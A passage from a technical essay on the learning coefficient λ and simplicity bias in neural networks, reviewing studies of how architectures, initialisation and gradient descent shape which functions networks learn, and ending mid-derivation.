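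Murfet and Troiani prove a general bound. If d kinds of misreading are possible and the program still gives the right answer after any C of them, then λ is at most

d / (2(C + 1))

In the example, d = 1 and C = 1, which gives 1/4. The bound applies only to the misreadings one allows. A misreading in the last step can change the answer with no time left to correct it, so in practice one has to protect some entries. The rules that carry out the vote can also fail, and including them may raise λ by more than the vote lowers it.

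A program that checks itself is usually longer than one that doesn't. *Simple versus Short* concludes that the simplicity bias in Bayesian statistics is not just a bias towards short descriptions, and urges caution when reasoning about what training favours.

A short program guarantees a low λ, but the converse does not hold. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) considers tables with room for N symbols and M states. If some program solves the task with only N′ of the symbols and M′ of the states, then λ is at most ½(M + N)M′N′, because the rules for unused symbols and states can contain anything, which leaves the corresponding weights free. λ also depends on how the program uses each symbol and state, which its length does not reflect.

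Murfet and Troiani's most detailed example is detectA, a machine that accepts any string of As and Bs that contains an A. It starts in a reject state and moves right past each B. When it reads an A, it enters an accept state and stays there. Its table has six rules, one for each pairing of a symbol (A, B or blank) with one of the two states. Each rule allows five kinds of misreading, so the space around the program has 30 dimensions.

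They ran the machine for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 never changed the answer on their own. For instance, it makes no difference what the table contains for a blank in the accept state, because the machine never gets there. A misreading that sends the machine from accept back to reject when it reads an A does matter, and the error rises steeply in that direction. Two combinations of the remaining six misreadings cancel to second order, which leaves only 4 of the 30 directions in which the error curves upwards. (Following the two combinations would require negative probabilities, so no actual noisy program lies along them.)

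A regular model with 30 weights would have λ = 15. For the same task, Clift and colleagues derived an upper bound of 8 and also estimated λ by sampling. Their rough estimates were between 6.5 and 8.1 for strings of up to seven letters, and between 3.2 and 3.4 for strings of up to ten. So λ also depends on which inputs the program has to handle.

Murfet and Troiani also examine a second, quite different machine for detectA, which a sampling program found. They compare the two machines in only one direction, the misreading that keeps the machine in reject when it first reaches an A, and the geometry in that direction is identical. The comparison therefore doesn't demonstrate their claim that algorithms for one function can differ in geometry. The bound for programs that correct errors supports the claim better.

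In an appendix, they say that the geometry depends on the encoding. They think it is probably unreasonable to expect a program to have one natural geometry, because the geometry reflects how errors enter the execution, and that depends on the machine executing the code. Their example is a universal machine that recognises part of a program, skips it and looks up the result in a built-in table. Misreadings in the skipped part then have no effect, so the geometry does not reflect the structure of that part. Different encodings of the same universal machine in their formalism could also give different geometries.

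They mention the hypothesis that some features of the geometry might be roughly independent of the machine, as Kolmogorov complexity is, but they know of no theory that supports it and find it unclear what statement one could hope for. Clift and colleagues instead suggest using the dependence, by changing the programming language to change λ and make learning more reliable. Giving the universal machine extra subroutines amounts to using a higher-level language.

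This position is consistent, and it answers Skalse's complaint about a type error by making λ a property of a mechanism on a particular machine. But λ then no longer measures the simplicity of functions. The stored bit has λ = 1/2 with one reading and 1/4 with a majority vote, and the function alone doesn't determine which value is right. We could assign the function the lowest λ among its implementations, but the architecture determines which implementations are available. So anyone who argues that low λ makes some kind of behaviour likely still has to say which architecture produces the behaviour and why that architecture is relevant.

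### Compressing language models

If λ describes a mechanism, it should have measurable consequences in a trained network. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for one in compression. They imagine a sender and a receiver who share a network architecture. The sender transmits a description of a function that predicts the data well, then uses the function's predictions to encode the data compactly. Functions that occupy more of the weight space get shorter descriptions.

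They prove that some code of this kind is longer than the ideal code only by the λ and m terms of Watanabe's free energy, up to a bounded remainder. They stress that this is very different from treating all the functions alike, as the Jeffreys prior does in a regular model, and that a function with a short description is simple according to the model's "own implicit bias". A receiver with a different architecture would need a different code.

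A less formal argument concerns how coarsely one can round the weights. If the loss may rise by at most ε, each of the d weights needs about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits. For ε equal to one in a thousand, a regular network with λ = d/2 needs about 5 bits per weight, and a network with λ = d/10 needs about 1. The argument compares only the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the low-loss region, and does not check that the cell fits inside the region.

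Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection between λ and compressibility on Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, at various points in training. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more values, and linear fits over selected stretches of training had an R² of at least 0.98. When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher λ were again mostly harder to compress, but the largest model levelled off late in training.

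This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the fits suggest. In most of the models, the estimated λ and the number of values needed both rise steadily during training, so they would be correlated even if λ had nothing to do with compression. Urdshals and colleagues report that the curves look similar when they plot the number of values against training time instead of λ. A rise of 0.5 in the loss is also large for a theory about small errors, since it means the model typically gives the correct next token about 39% less probability. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimates depend on settings that the theory does not fully determine.

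All the Pythia models also share one basic architecture, so the experiments don't show whether λ is comparable between architectures. One could test this by training two different architectures until they make nearly the same predictions, then checking whether the one with lower λ per weight tolerates coarser rounding.

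## How far architectures agree in favouring simple functions

The choice of architecture would hardly matter if almost all usable architectures favoured the same functions. One general argument suggests that random weights should give simple functions in nearly any network, and researchers have tested this in many designs. Most of their experiments measure P(f), the probability that random weights give the function f. This is a different quantity from the learning coefficient λ, so λ might still differ between architectures even if P(f) were the same in all of them.

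### An upper bound from a coding argument

Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a general result about maps whose inputs someone draws at random. For a neural network the inputs are the weights, the outputs are functions, and the result is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) is a computable estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, usually based on how far a compression program can shrink the list of f's outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

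Suppose a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A program that contains the network's design can go through all settings of the weights, count how often each function appears, and give more common functions shorter code words. A standard code needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so a function that turns up once in a million draws gets a code word of about 20 bits. The program and the code word together describe the function, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 20 bits plus the length of the program. This gives the bound with a = 1 and b equal to the program's length.

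The bound is informative only if the program is much shorter than the description of a typical function. It usually is, because a few lines of code can specify an architecture with billions of weights. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) add in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only functions for which that complexity is large enough. Nobody fully understands why the bound works so well with compression programs and small networks.

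Because the bound is an upper bound, it keeps each complex function rare but doesn't make any simple function common. It even allows a network with no bias. With 7 Boolean inputs, there are 2^128 possible functions. If a map gave each one probability 2^(−128), the bound would still hold, because any function can be described in about 128 bits by listing its 128 outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not prove that a map is biased. It only limits what any bias can look like.

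The bound also does not determine which simple functions are common. We saw two polynomial models that rank x⁴ and the constant function in opposite orders. Either function takes only a few bits to describe, so both models satisfy the bound. Polynomials can also satisfy it and still generalise badly. For example, the degree-10 polynomial through 11 evenly spaced points on the curve 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1 misses the curve by almost 2 near the ends, although the curve never rises above 1. The 11 points determine all 11 coefficients, so a different prior on the coefficients would not help. Yet evaluating a polynomial takes a very short program, so the coding argument applies to polynomials just as it does to neural networks.

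Mingard and colleagues point out that the probability the bound predicts depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may not reflect differences between networks that matter in practice. A good fit to the bound in two architectures is therefore weak evidence that they favour the same functions.

### Random weights on Boolean inputs

Researchers have to sample networks to find out which functions are common. When Valle Pérez and colleagues counted how often each function appeared, the counts fitted Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. The hundredth most common function, for example, appears a hundredth as often as the most common one. With 2^128 functions, this law gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%.

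Valle Pérez and colleagues also found a bias towards simple labellings in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In a separate test, they trained a convolutional and a fully connected network on 10,000 images from each of three data sets, with the labels merged into two groups. The convolutional network's error rates were 2.3% on handwritten digits, 7.1% on pictures of clothing and 32.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.1%, 7.0% and 34.1% for the fully connected network. The two architectures therefore generalised about equally well, at least on small training sets with two labels.

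A perceptron, one of the simplest networks, multiplies each of its n binary inputs by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of possible combinations of inputs for which it outputs 1. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues proved that if flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged, then every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

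The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. For example, suppose n = 2 and the weights have sizes 1 and 2. The inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Weights | Sums for the four inputs | t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| −1 and 2 | 0, −1, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 1 and −2 | 0, 1, −2, −1 | 1 |
| −1 and −2 | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 0 |

Each choice of signs gives a different t, and all four choices are equally likely. The same happens for any n and almost any sizes.

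With seven-bit inputs, the perceptron therefore outputs 0 for every input with probability 1/128. It outputs 1 for exactly one input with the same probability, but that probability is divided among seven functions. For exactly 64 inputs, it is divided among a great many. Individual functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s are therefore much more probable on average than balanced ones. This holds for both Gaussian and uniform weights, but among functions that output 1 for the same number of inputs, the probabilities depend on the weight distribution, and the bias towards simple functions was weaker with uniform weights. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks, adding layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs) strengthens the bias towards functions with unequal outputs.

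A preference for unequal outputs differs from a preference for short programs, as parity shows. Parity is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. A very short program computes it, but half of its outputs are 1, and no perceptron can express it. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford thesis, studies discrete networks whose settings correspond to formulas that join several "and" clauses with "or". In these networks, a function's probability falls exponentially with the length of its shortest such formula. Parity of seven inputs needs 64 clauses, so it is complex for these networks. Mingard found that high-order parities remained hard to learn even with more data.

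### The same layers with larger weights

In most of these experiments the bias towards simplicity was hard to change, so something else about the networks might have explained why they generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to vary the bias alone in their paper on an inbuilt Occam's razor, which forms a chapter of the thesis. They used a tanh network with ten layers of 40 units, drew its weights from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8, and took 100 million samples. Large weights put a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

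The bias weakened as the standard deviation increased. Even at 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But roughly twice as many functions need K + 1 bits as need K bits. At a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a function roughly halves with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel and random draws are spread about evenly over levels of complexity. At 8, the probability falls more slowly, so most draws are complex functions.

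Mingard also reports training these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and testing them on the rest. For simple target functions, networks that started with large weights made many more errors than those that started with small weights, and they usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, errors also rose with the size of the initial weights in networks with 2, 5 or 10 layers of 200 tanh units. With ReLUs in place of tanh, the size of the initial weights barely affected the bias towards simple functions on Boolean inputs.

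Both Gaussian priors are positive everywhere, so if the error is smooth, each setting of the weights has the same local learning coefficient whether the standard deviation is 1 or 8. The network nevertheless generalises well on simple targets under one prior and poorly under the other. It has nearly 15,000 weights, and the narrower Gaussian is eight times denser at zero for each of them. When all the weights are near zero, the narrower prior is therefore more than 10^13,000 times denser than the wider one, and this whole factor is part of the constant that λ leaves out.

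I think this is the clearest experimental reason not to overinterpret the invariance of λ. But it doesn't refute the reply from practice, because developers choose the initial variance along with the architecture, and they choose values that work.

### The same curve with different functions on it

The thesis also has the best evidence for agreement between architectures. Mingard and his co-authors sampled random fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, transformers, graph networks and LSTMs. For each one they chose 20 or 100 inputs, such as images or film reviews, and recorded which of two labels the network gave each input. Apart from the few most common labellings, the probabilities of the labellings followed Zipf's law in all these architectures. With 20 inputs there are only about a million possible labellings, so they could check nearly the whole curve.

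But the curve shows only how unequal the probabilities are, not which functions have the high ones. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ functions, and under Zipf's law the million most common account for about a fifth of all draws. Two networks could both follow the law and share none of their million most common functions.

The thesis directly compares the rankings for a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet (a deep network with residual connections), all labelling the same 20 images from CIFAR-10. The same function often had quite different ranks in two architectures, and the differences were far larger than those between two independent samples from one architecture. Mingard had expected this, because trained ResNets beat fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 by tens of percentage points.

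Zipf's law can hold even when a network's preferences are useless. This can happen in very deep tanh networks with large weights, where all pairs of inputs come to look equally similar, so the prior contains no information about the structure of the inputs.

A much flatter curve rules out good learning. Suppose a function's probability is proportional to 1/rank^α with α below 1, and the learner sees the correct labels for half of a very large set of inputs. Mingard proves a lower bound on the error for the other half that holds even if the prior ranks functions by how close they are to the truth, which is the best possible order. For α = 1/2, the bound is about 29%. He suggests that architectures with flatter curves may never have been widely adopted because they learn badly. If so, architectures agree partly because people selected the ones that learn well.

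### Activations, residual connections and normalisation

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that simplicity bias is not a general property of neural networks. They drew random weights for networks with two real-valued inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They measured each image's complexity by how quickly it varied from point to point, the degree of the polynomials needed to represent it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely.

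| Part of the design | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU activations | low at every depth and size of the weights |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine activations | rises steeply with depth and the size of the weights |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling a layer's signals to a standard mean and spread) | removes the effect of the size of the weights |
| Residual connections | keep complexity low for every activation |
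| Multiplying internal signals together | raises complexity, even with ReLUs |
| Width | none |

Teney and colleagues found similar effects in an untrained GPT-2. They sampled its weights 1,000 times, generated 100 tokens each time, and measured the sequences' complexity by how well they compressed. The standard design gave fairly simple sequences. ReLUs made them simpler still, while tanh and sine activations made them more complex. Transformers combine parts that raise complexity, such as the multiplications in attention, with parts that lower it, such as residual connections and layer normalisation.

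They also built a network whose weights are the amplitudes and phases of a fixed set of sine waves. With enough waves, it can reproduce any function on a grid, including any that a large ReLU network can express there. With random weights, it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it to fit data, but it is practically useless for predicting new points. The two networks come close to being parametrisations of the same function class that favour very different functions, although nobody would use the sine-wave network for ordinary learning.

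The complexity of random functions also affected the trained networks. In one task the input was a list of integers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label change more often. ReLU networks learned only the version with 10. They fitted the training data for the other two perfectly but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once the researchers tuned a factor that scales the signals. But some activations failed whatever the factor, so matching the task's complexity is not enough to learn it.

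These experiments mostly used small networks and low-dimensional inputs, but they show that an ordinary design choice, such as the activation function, can determine whether a network has a simplicity bias at all. The designs that most developers use favour simple functions, and Teney and colleagues think these designs became popular through a collective search for what works on real data.

### Whether one bias suits every task

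One way to test that explanation is to let an optimiser choose the architecture. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned new activation functions for particular tasks. For image classification, the best ones were nearly identical to ReLUs and their smooth variant, GELUs. For several other tasks, the best ones favoured more complex functions and performed better than ReLUs.

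In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly replaced a transformer's activation function and the exponential in its attention with adjustable piecewise-linear curves. They fitted the curves on data not used to train the weights, then froze them and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, the new designs learned two to three times faster than a standard transformer. Most of these gains did not transfer, and a design tuned for one algorithmic task often did worse than the standard transformer on another.

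On English text and computer code, the gains were small but mostly carried over to other data sets. Several slightly different designs therefore seem to have similar and useful biases for predicting language. The standard transformer is not a local optimum among them, because small changes to its curves improve it.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of fully connected layers) on learning the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. With 16 bits, both learned the rule reliably from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs. Countless other functions fit those examples, so the two architectures agreed in favouring the parity rule over them.

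The architectures differed on harder versions of the task. With ten times as many examples and the same 10,000 training steps, the multilayer perceptron could handle 22 bits, but the transformer did worse than before. When some training labels were wrong, the transformer did better, whereas the perceptron tended to memorise the errors.

Part of this difference comes from the speed of training. On 18 bits with 80,000 examples, the transformer was at chance after 10,000 steps but perfect when Paren allowed it 100,000. The extra steps change neither the architecture nor the weight space, so the early failure is little evidence about P(f) or λ. The transformer also had about 35 times as many weights and was trained with a different learning rate and different regularisation, so Paren presents the results as a comparison of architectures together with these choices.

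Whether two networks appear to have similar biases can depend on the measure. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They divided each model's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image by its sensitivity to fine ones, so a higher ratio means a stronger simplicity bias. The ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for a ResNet with 50 layers and 0.57 for a ResNet with 101 layers, so even two networks of the same type can differ considerably. An older measure that did not separate coarse from fine patterns gave almost the same value for the transformer and the smaller ResNet, although their ratios differ by a factor of two.

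### A volume and a rate of shrinkage

None of these experiments measures λ. To see how P(f) and λ are related, recall how the volume of weights with error below t shrinks:

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1)

In the Boolean experiments, the researchers round a network's output to 0 or 1, so a whole region of weight space gives exactly f. If the error is the share of the 128 inputs on which the network disagrees with f, then V(t) stops shrinking once t is below 1/128 and equals P(f). The exponent is then zero for every function the network can produce with positive probability, and the constant c is P(f).

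For real-valued outputs, the weights that give one exact function usually have zero volume, so P(f) is zero for each individual function. If we also count weights that match the function within some tolerance, the learning coefficient λ describes how quickly their volume vanishes as the tolerance shrinks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) directly estimates the volume of a region around a trained network rather than the exponent λ.

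The difference also matters as data accumulate. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) models a learner that uses a fixed number of bits to describe a function and further bits for each data point it predicts poorly. For Boolean functions, −log₂ P(f) is a fixed number of bits of this kind, whereas the term from λ grows with log n.

Two networks can have the same P(f) but different λ. Suppose the networks with outputs wx and w³x classify an input by whether the output is positive. Cubing a weight keeps its sign, so every classification has the same probability in both networks. But for the real-valued outputs, the zero function has λ = 1/2 in the first network and 1/6 in the second. Conversely, the tanh networks with small and large initial weights have equal learning coefficients but very different probabilities.

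The network of sine waves is an odder case, because λ strongly favours functions made of few waves even though the network's random functions look like noise. Suppose the network has 100 waves. Each wave present in the true function adds 1 to λ, because the data determine both its size and its phase. Each absent wave adds 1/2, because only its size must be zero. A single wave therefore has λ = 50.5, and a function that needs all 100 waves has λ = 100. A slow wave and a fast one also have the same λ, whereas most measures of simplicity favour the slow one.

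### Learning coefficients across architectures

The best evidence about λ itself comes from deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi has derived exact values. Lau and colleagues plotted these values for many randomly chosen networks and observed that λ falls as depth increases. If the inputs, the outputs and all the hidden layers have d units, every depth gives the same function class, all linear maps from d inputs to d outputs. For a true map of rank r and a network with L weight matrices, Aoyagi's formula then reduces to

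λ = d²/2 − (d − r)² · (L − 1)/(4L)

when L divides d − r, and to almost the same value otherwise. For d = 100 this gives the following.

| Weight matrices | λ of the zero map | λ of a map of rank 50 | λ of a map of full rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3,750 | 4,687.5 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 2,750 | 4,437.5 | 5,000 |

Networks with two or more matrices all rank the maps in the same way, with lower rank giving lower λ, though the strength of this preference varies with depth. This is roughly what Hoogland hoped for when he conjectured that the coefficients in two model classes might be related by a monotonic function. But with a single matrix, λ is the same for every rank, and with two matrices, the zero map loses its advantage once the hidden layer has at least 200 units.

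Researchers know much less about nonlinear networks. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) notes that an algebraic procedure for calculating λ exists, but that nobody knows how λ depends on the size of the learning machine. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that finds exact coefficients for models with two weights. Researchers estimate local coefficients for parts of transformers by sampling, and have no exact values to compare with the estimates.

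Most of the empirical work studies one family of models at a time. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that local learning coefficients can differ between models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) varies the degree of a polynomial model and the rank of a network, but does not compare architectures on a common task. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) follows one kind of network through training.

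There seems to be no published study that compares the local learning coefficients of the same functions across different nonlinear architectures trained on the same task. One difficulty is that the estimator has a setting for how close the sampler stays to the trained weights, and a value that suits one architecture may not suit another. A useful study would also need at least two functions per architecture, such as a simple and a complex one that fit the same training data. With only one function, it could test whether that function's coefficient is the same across architectures, but not whether the architectures rank functions in the same order.

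## Whether training follows the measure that the weights define

According to the reply from practice, we should find out how much of a network's weight space gives each function. But developers train networks by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until some fit the data. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a small batch of examples determines each step. So the reply needs the further premise that gradient descent reaches functions roughly in proportion to the weight space they occupy.

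Chiang and colleagues proposed a closely related idea, the volume hypothesis, in 2022. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the claim that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have much more probability than those that do not.

Researchers can test whether training follows this measure by "guess and check". They draw weights from the prior until a network fits all the training data, record how well it does on new data, and compare many such networks with ones that gradient descent found. A stricter test is whether both methods find the same functions equally often, since they could generalise equally well while finding different ones. Guessing takes far more draws as the training set grows. If a random network gave each image one of two labels with equal probability, it would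 fit 16 images about once in 65,000 draws, and 32 images about once in four billion.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose distinguish two versions of the premise. In the strong version, training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) gives this version some theoretical support. According to the paper, SGD with a constant step size first approaches an optimum and then bounces around it, which with suitable settings approximates sampling from the posterior.

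Scherlis and Belrose still think the strong version is probably false for real networks. Suppose the loss curves 100 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The posterior is then about 10 times narrower in the steep direction. But gradient descent without noise shrinks the spread of the initial weights exponentially, and faster where the curvature is greater. When the spread in the flat direction has fallen by a tenth, the spread in the steep direction is more than 30,000 times smaller than it was initially. The noise in SGD doesn't correct this, because it is stronger in steep directions. Under their weaker version, the probability that training ends in each separate region of low loss is proportional to the region's prior probability, however training distributes the weights inside it. That would be enough for most uses of the reply from practice.

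### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) carried out the stricter test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, which provides the best early evidence. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 rectified linear units and about 1.9 million weights. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, stopped as soon as it made no training errors, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They repeated the training a million times, treating each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings of the test images as a separate function.

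They could not guess weights that fit 10,000 images, so they used the Gaussian process for very wide networks to draw a million functions from the approximate posterior. The SGD and Bayesian samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian draws.

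This agreement is much closer than one would expect if some unrelated rule determined which functions SGD finds. An idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, predicted SGD less well. It never found the functions that about a third of the SGD runs reached. Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for an LSTM on film reviews.

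The agreement weakened when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs, and the optimiser's average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian draws. Mingard and colleagues argue that when some functions occupy vastly more weight space than others, almost any search will find them first, but that random labels make the posterior less uneven, so the details of the search matter more.

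Even with clean labels, the optimiser's settings had some effect. With Adam, a common optimiser, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size grew from 32 to 512 images. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. That seems right if the question is why networks generalise at all, but a developer would care that the error rate more than doubled.

### Small training sets and wide networks

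Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They guessed weights for finite-width networks instead, which limited them to two classes and at most 32 training images.

In one experiment, SGD and guessing each produced 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly labelled 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When every initial weight was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the experiments by Chiang and colleagues, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guessing 82.8%, which seems to support the volume hypothesis. But with a standard initialisation, which draws smaller weights for layers with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3% while guessing stayed about the same.

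In these networks, multiplying all the weights of a layer by ten multiplies the outputs by ten and leaves every classification unchanged, so the scale makes no difference to guessing. It does affect SGD, because large weights give large outputs, and once these are on the correct side of the boundary, the loss is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes. Training then stops with some images barely on the correct side.

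Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks they had found by guessing, which already fitted the training data perfectly. In almost all cases SGD improved the test accuracy, to about the level reached by ordinary training. So with this few images, the functions that SGD tends to find occupy only a small part of the weight space that fits the data. Widening the networks improved test accuracy with SGD but hardly changed it with guessing, and did not change the probability that a random network fits the data. Adding layers lowered test accuracy with guessing, and either lowered it or left it unchanged with SGD.

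Alexander and colleagues proved that width can make the two methods differ completely. Their learner has to reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries, and represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices. In their experiments, the true matrix was 5×5 with rank one, and the learner had 15 measurements for its 25 entries. Many matrices fit those measurements, but few of them have rank one.

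As the layers become wider, a product of random matrices becomes more like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. The measured combinations then give no information about the others. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for a fixed tolerance on the training error, guessing becomes no better than ignoring the data. An earlier theorem for products of two matrices shows that gradient descent from small initial weights still recovers the matrix. Alexander and colleagues found the same contrast between guessing and gradient descent in experiments with linear and tanh networks.

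By contrast, guessing succeeds more often as depth grows, because a product of many random square matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one. The probability of failure falls at least as fast as one over the depth. This second theorem assumes linear layers, a true matrix of rank one, and a prior that keeps the size of the product fixed.

The learning coefficients we saw for linear networks support the same conclusion. With two weight matrices and a sufficiently wide hidden layer, low-rank maps have no lower λ than other maps, although they do in deeper networks of equal width. Gradient descent still finds low-rank maps in the wide two-layer network, even though neither the prior nor λ favours them, so a forecast from the measure on weights would miss the low rank of what this network learns.

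### Larger training sets

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses molecular simulation methods from physics to estimate, without guessing, how much weight space belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. It covers four tasks and networks of up to about a million weights. Among networks with low training loss, the most common ones generally performed at least as well on the test as networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

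In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suggested that the amount of training data might explain the conflict, since Peleg and Hein had used very little. They studied three convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each weight being either −1 or 1. The networks sorted handwritten digits or pictures of clothing into ten classes.

They counted the networks with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and it tends to reject moves towards the common combinations. It therefore spends about as much time on rare combinations as on common ones, and the counts can be calculated from the corrections needed to achieve this. The slowest run took 645 hours.

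The table gives results for their basic network. The third column is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
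| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks with more data. It does shrink in percentage points, but for the digits, random sampling goes from 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to 2.2 times as many as the data increases, so the two methods are not clearly converging. With small batches instead of the full training set at each step, the ratio for this network does fall, from 1.6 to 1.4. The clothing results support the conclusion better.

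The amount of data is still a plausible part of the explanation. Mingard and colleagues found close agreement with 10,000 images, and the agreement became closer as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000. But the experiments also differ in their networks, tasks and methods of estimating volume. For example, Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks made random sampling more accurate, but Peleg and Hein did not.

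### A guarantee for random networks

The most general theorem so far is by Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They consider a network of rectified linear units with width W and depth D, and a learner that picks its weights uniformly from all the settings within a fixed range that fit n training examples. Suppose a smaller network with width w and depth d can compute the true function. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the learner is noticeably wrong is at most of order

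wdWD/n

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. If W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product wdWD is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights. The learner can therefore generalise with far fewer examples than weights, although nothing in its rule mentions simplicity.

The proof relies on the large network being able to contain the small one in very many ways. Earlier proofs counted these ways for weights limited to a few discrete values. With continuous weights, a single exact copy has zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that every weight can vary a little without changing the function too much. They call this construction a deep lift.

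This is good evidence that the measure on weights can be enough for generalisation, but the theorem is not about gradient descent, and Madhow and Wang say that their learner is infeasible to run. The theorem also does not conflict with the result of Alexander and colleagues, because its bound grows in proportion to W and so, for a fixed number of examples, becomes uninformative in a wide enough network.

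Madhow and Wang extend the guarantee to training sets with a fraction ε of the labels corrupted. The error is of order Wε when the network is deep and there is enough data. For a network of width W = 1,000, the guarantee is informative only if well under one label in a thousand is corrupted.

As with Watanabe's bounds, "small" means needing few units of this architecture. So the theorem shows how an architecture's measure can guide a learner, but it doesn't remove the dependence on the architecture.

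### Gradient descent in different coordinates

Gradient descent, like the Bayesian picture, depends on how weights map to functions. Rejecting the Bayesian picture therefore doesn't avoid the arbitrary choice, even if gradient descent determines what a network learns and the measure on weights doesn't matter.

Take the line with slope c again, and let c = u³. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to u is 3u² times the gradient with respect to c. Gradient descent moves u against this gradient, and any small change in u changes c by 3u² times as much. So c moves at

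−9u⁴ = −9c^(4/3)

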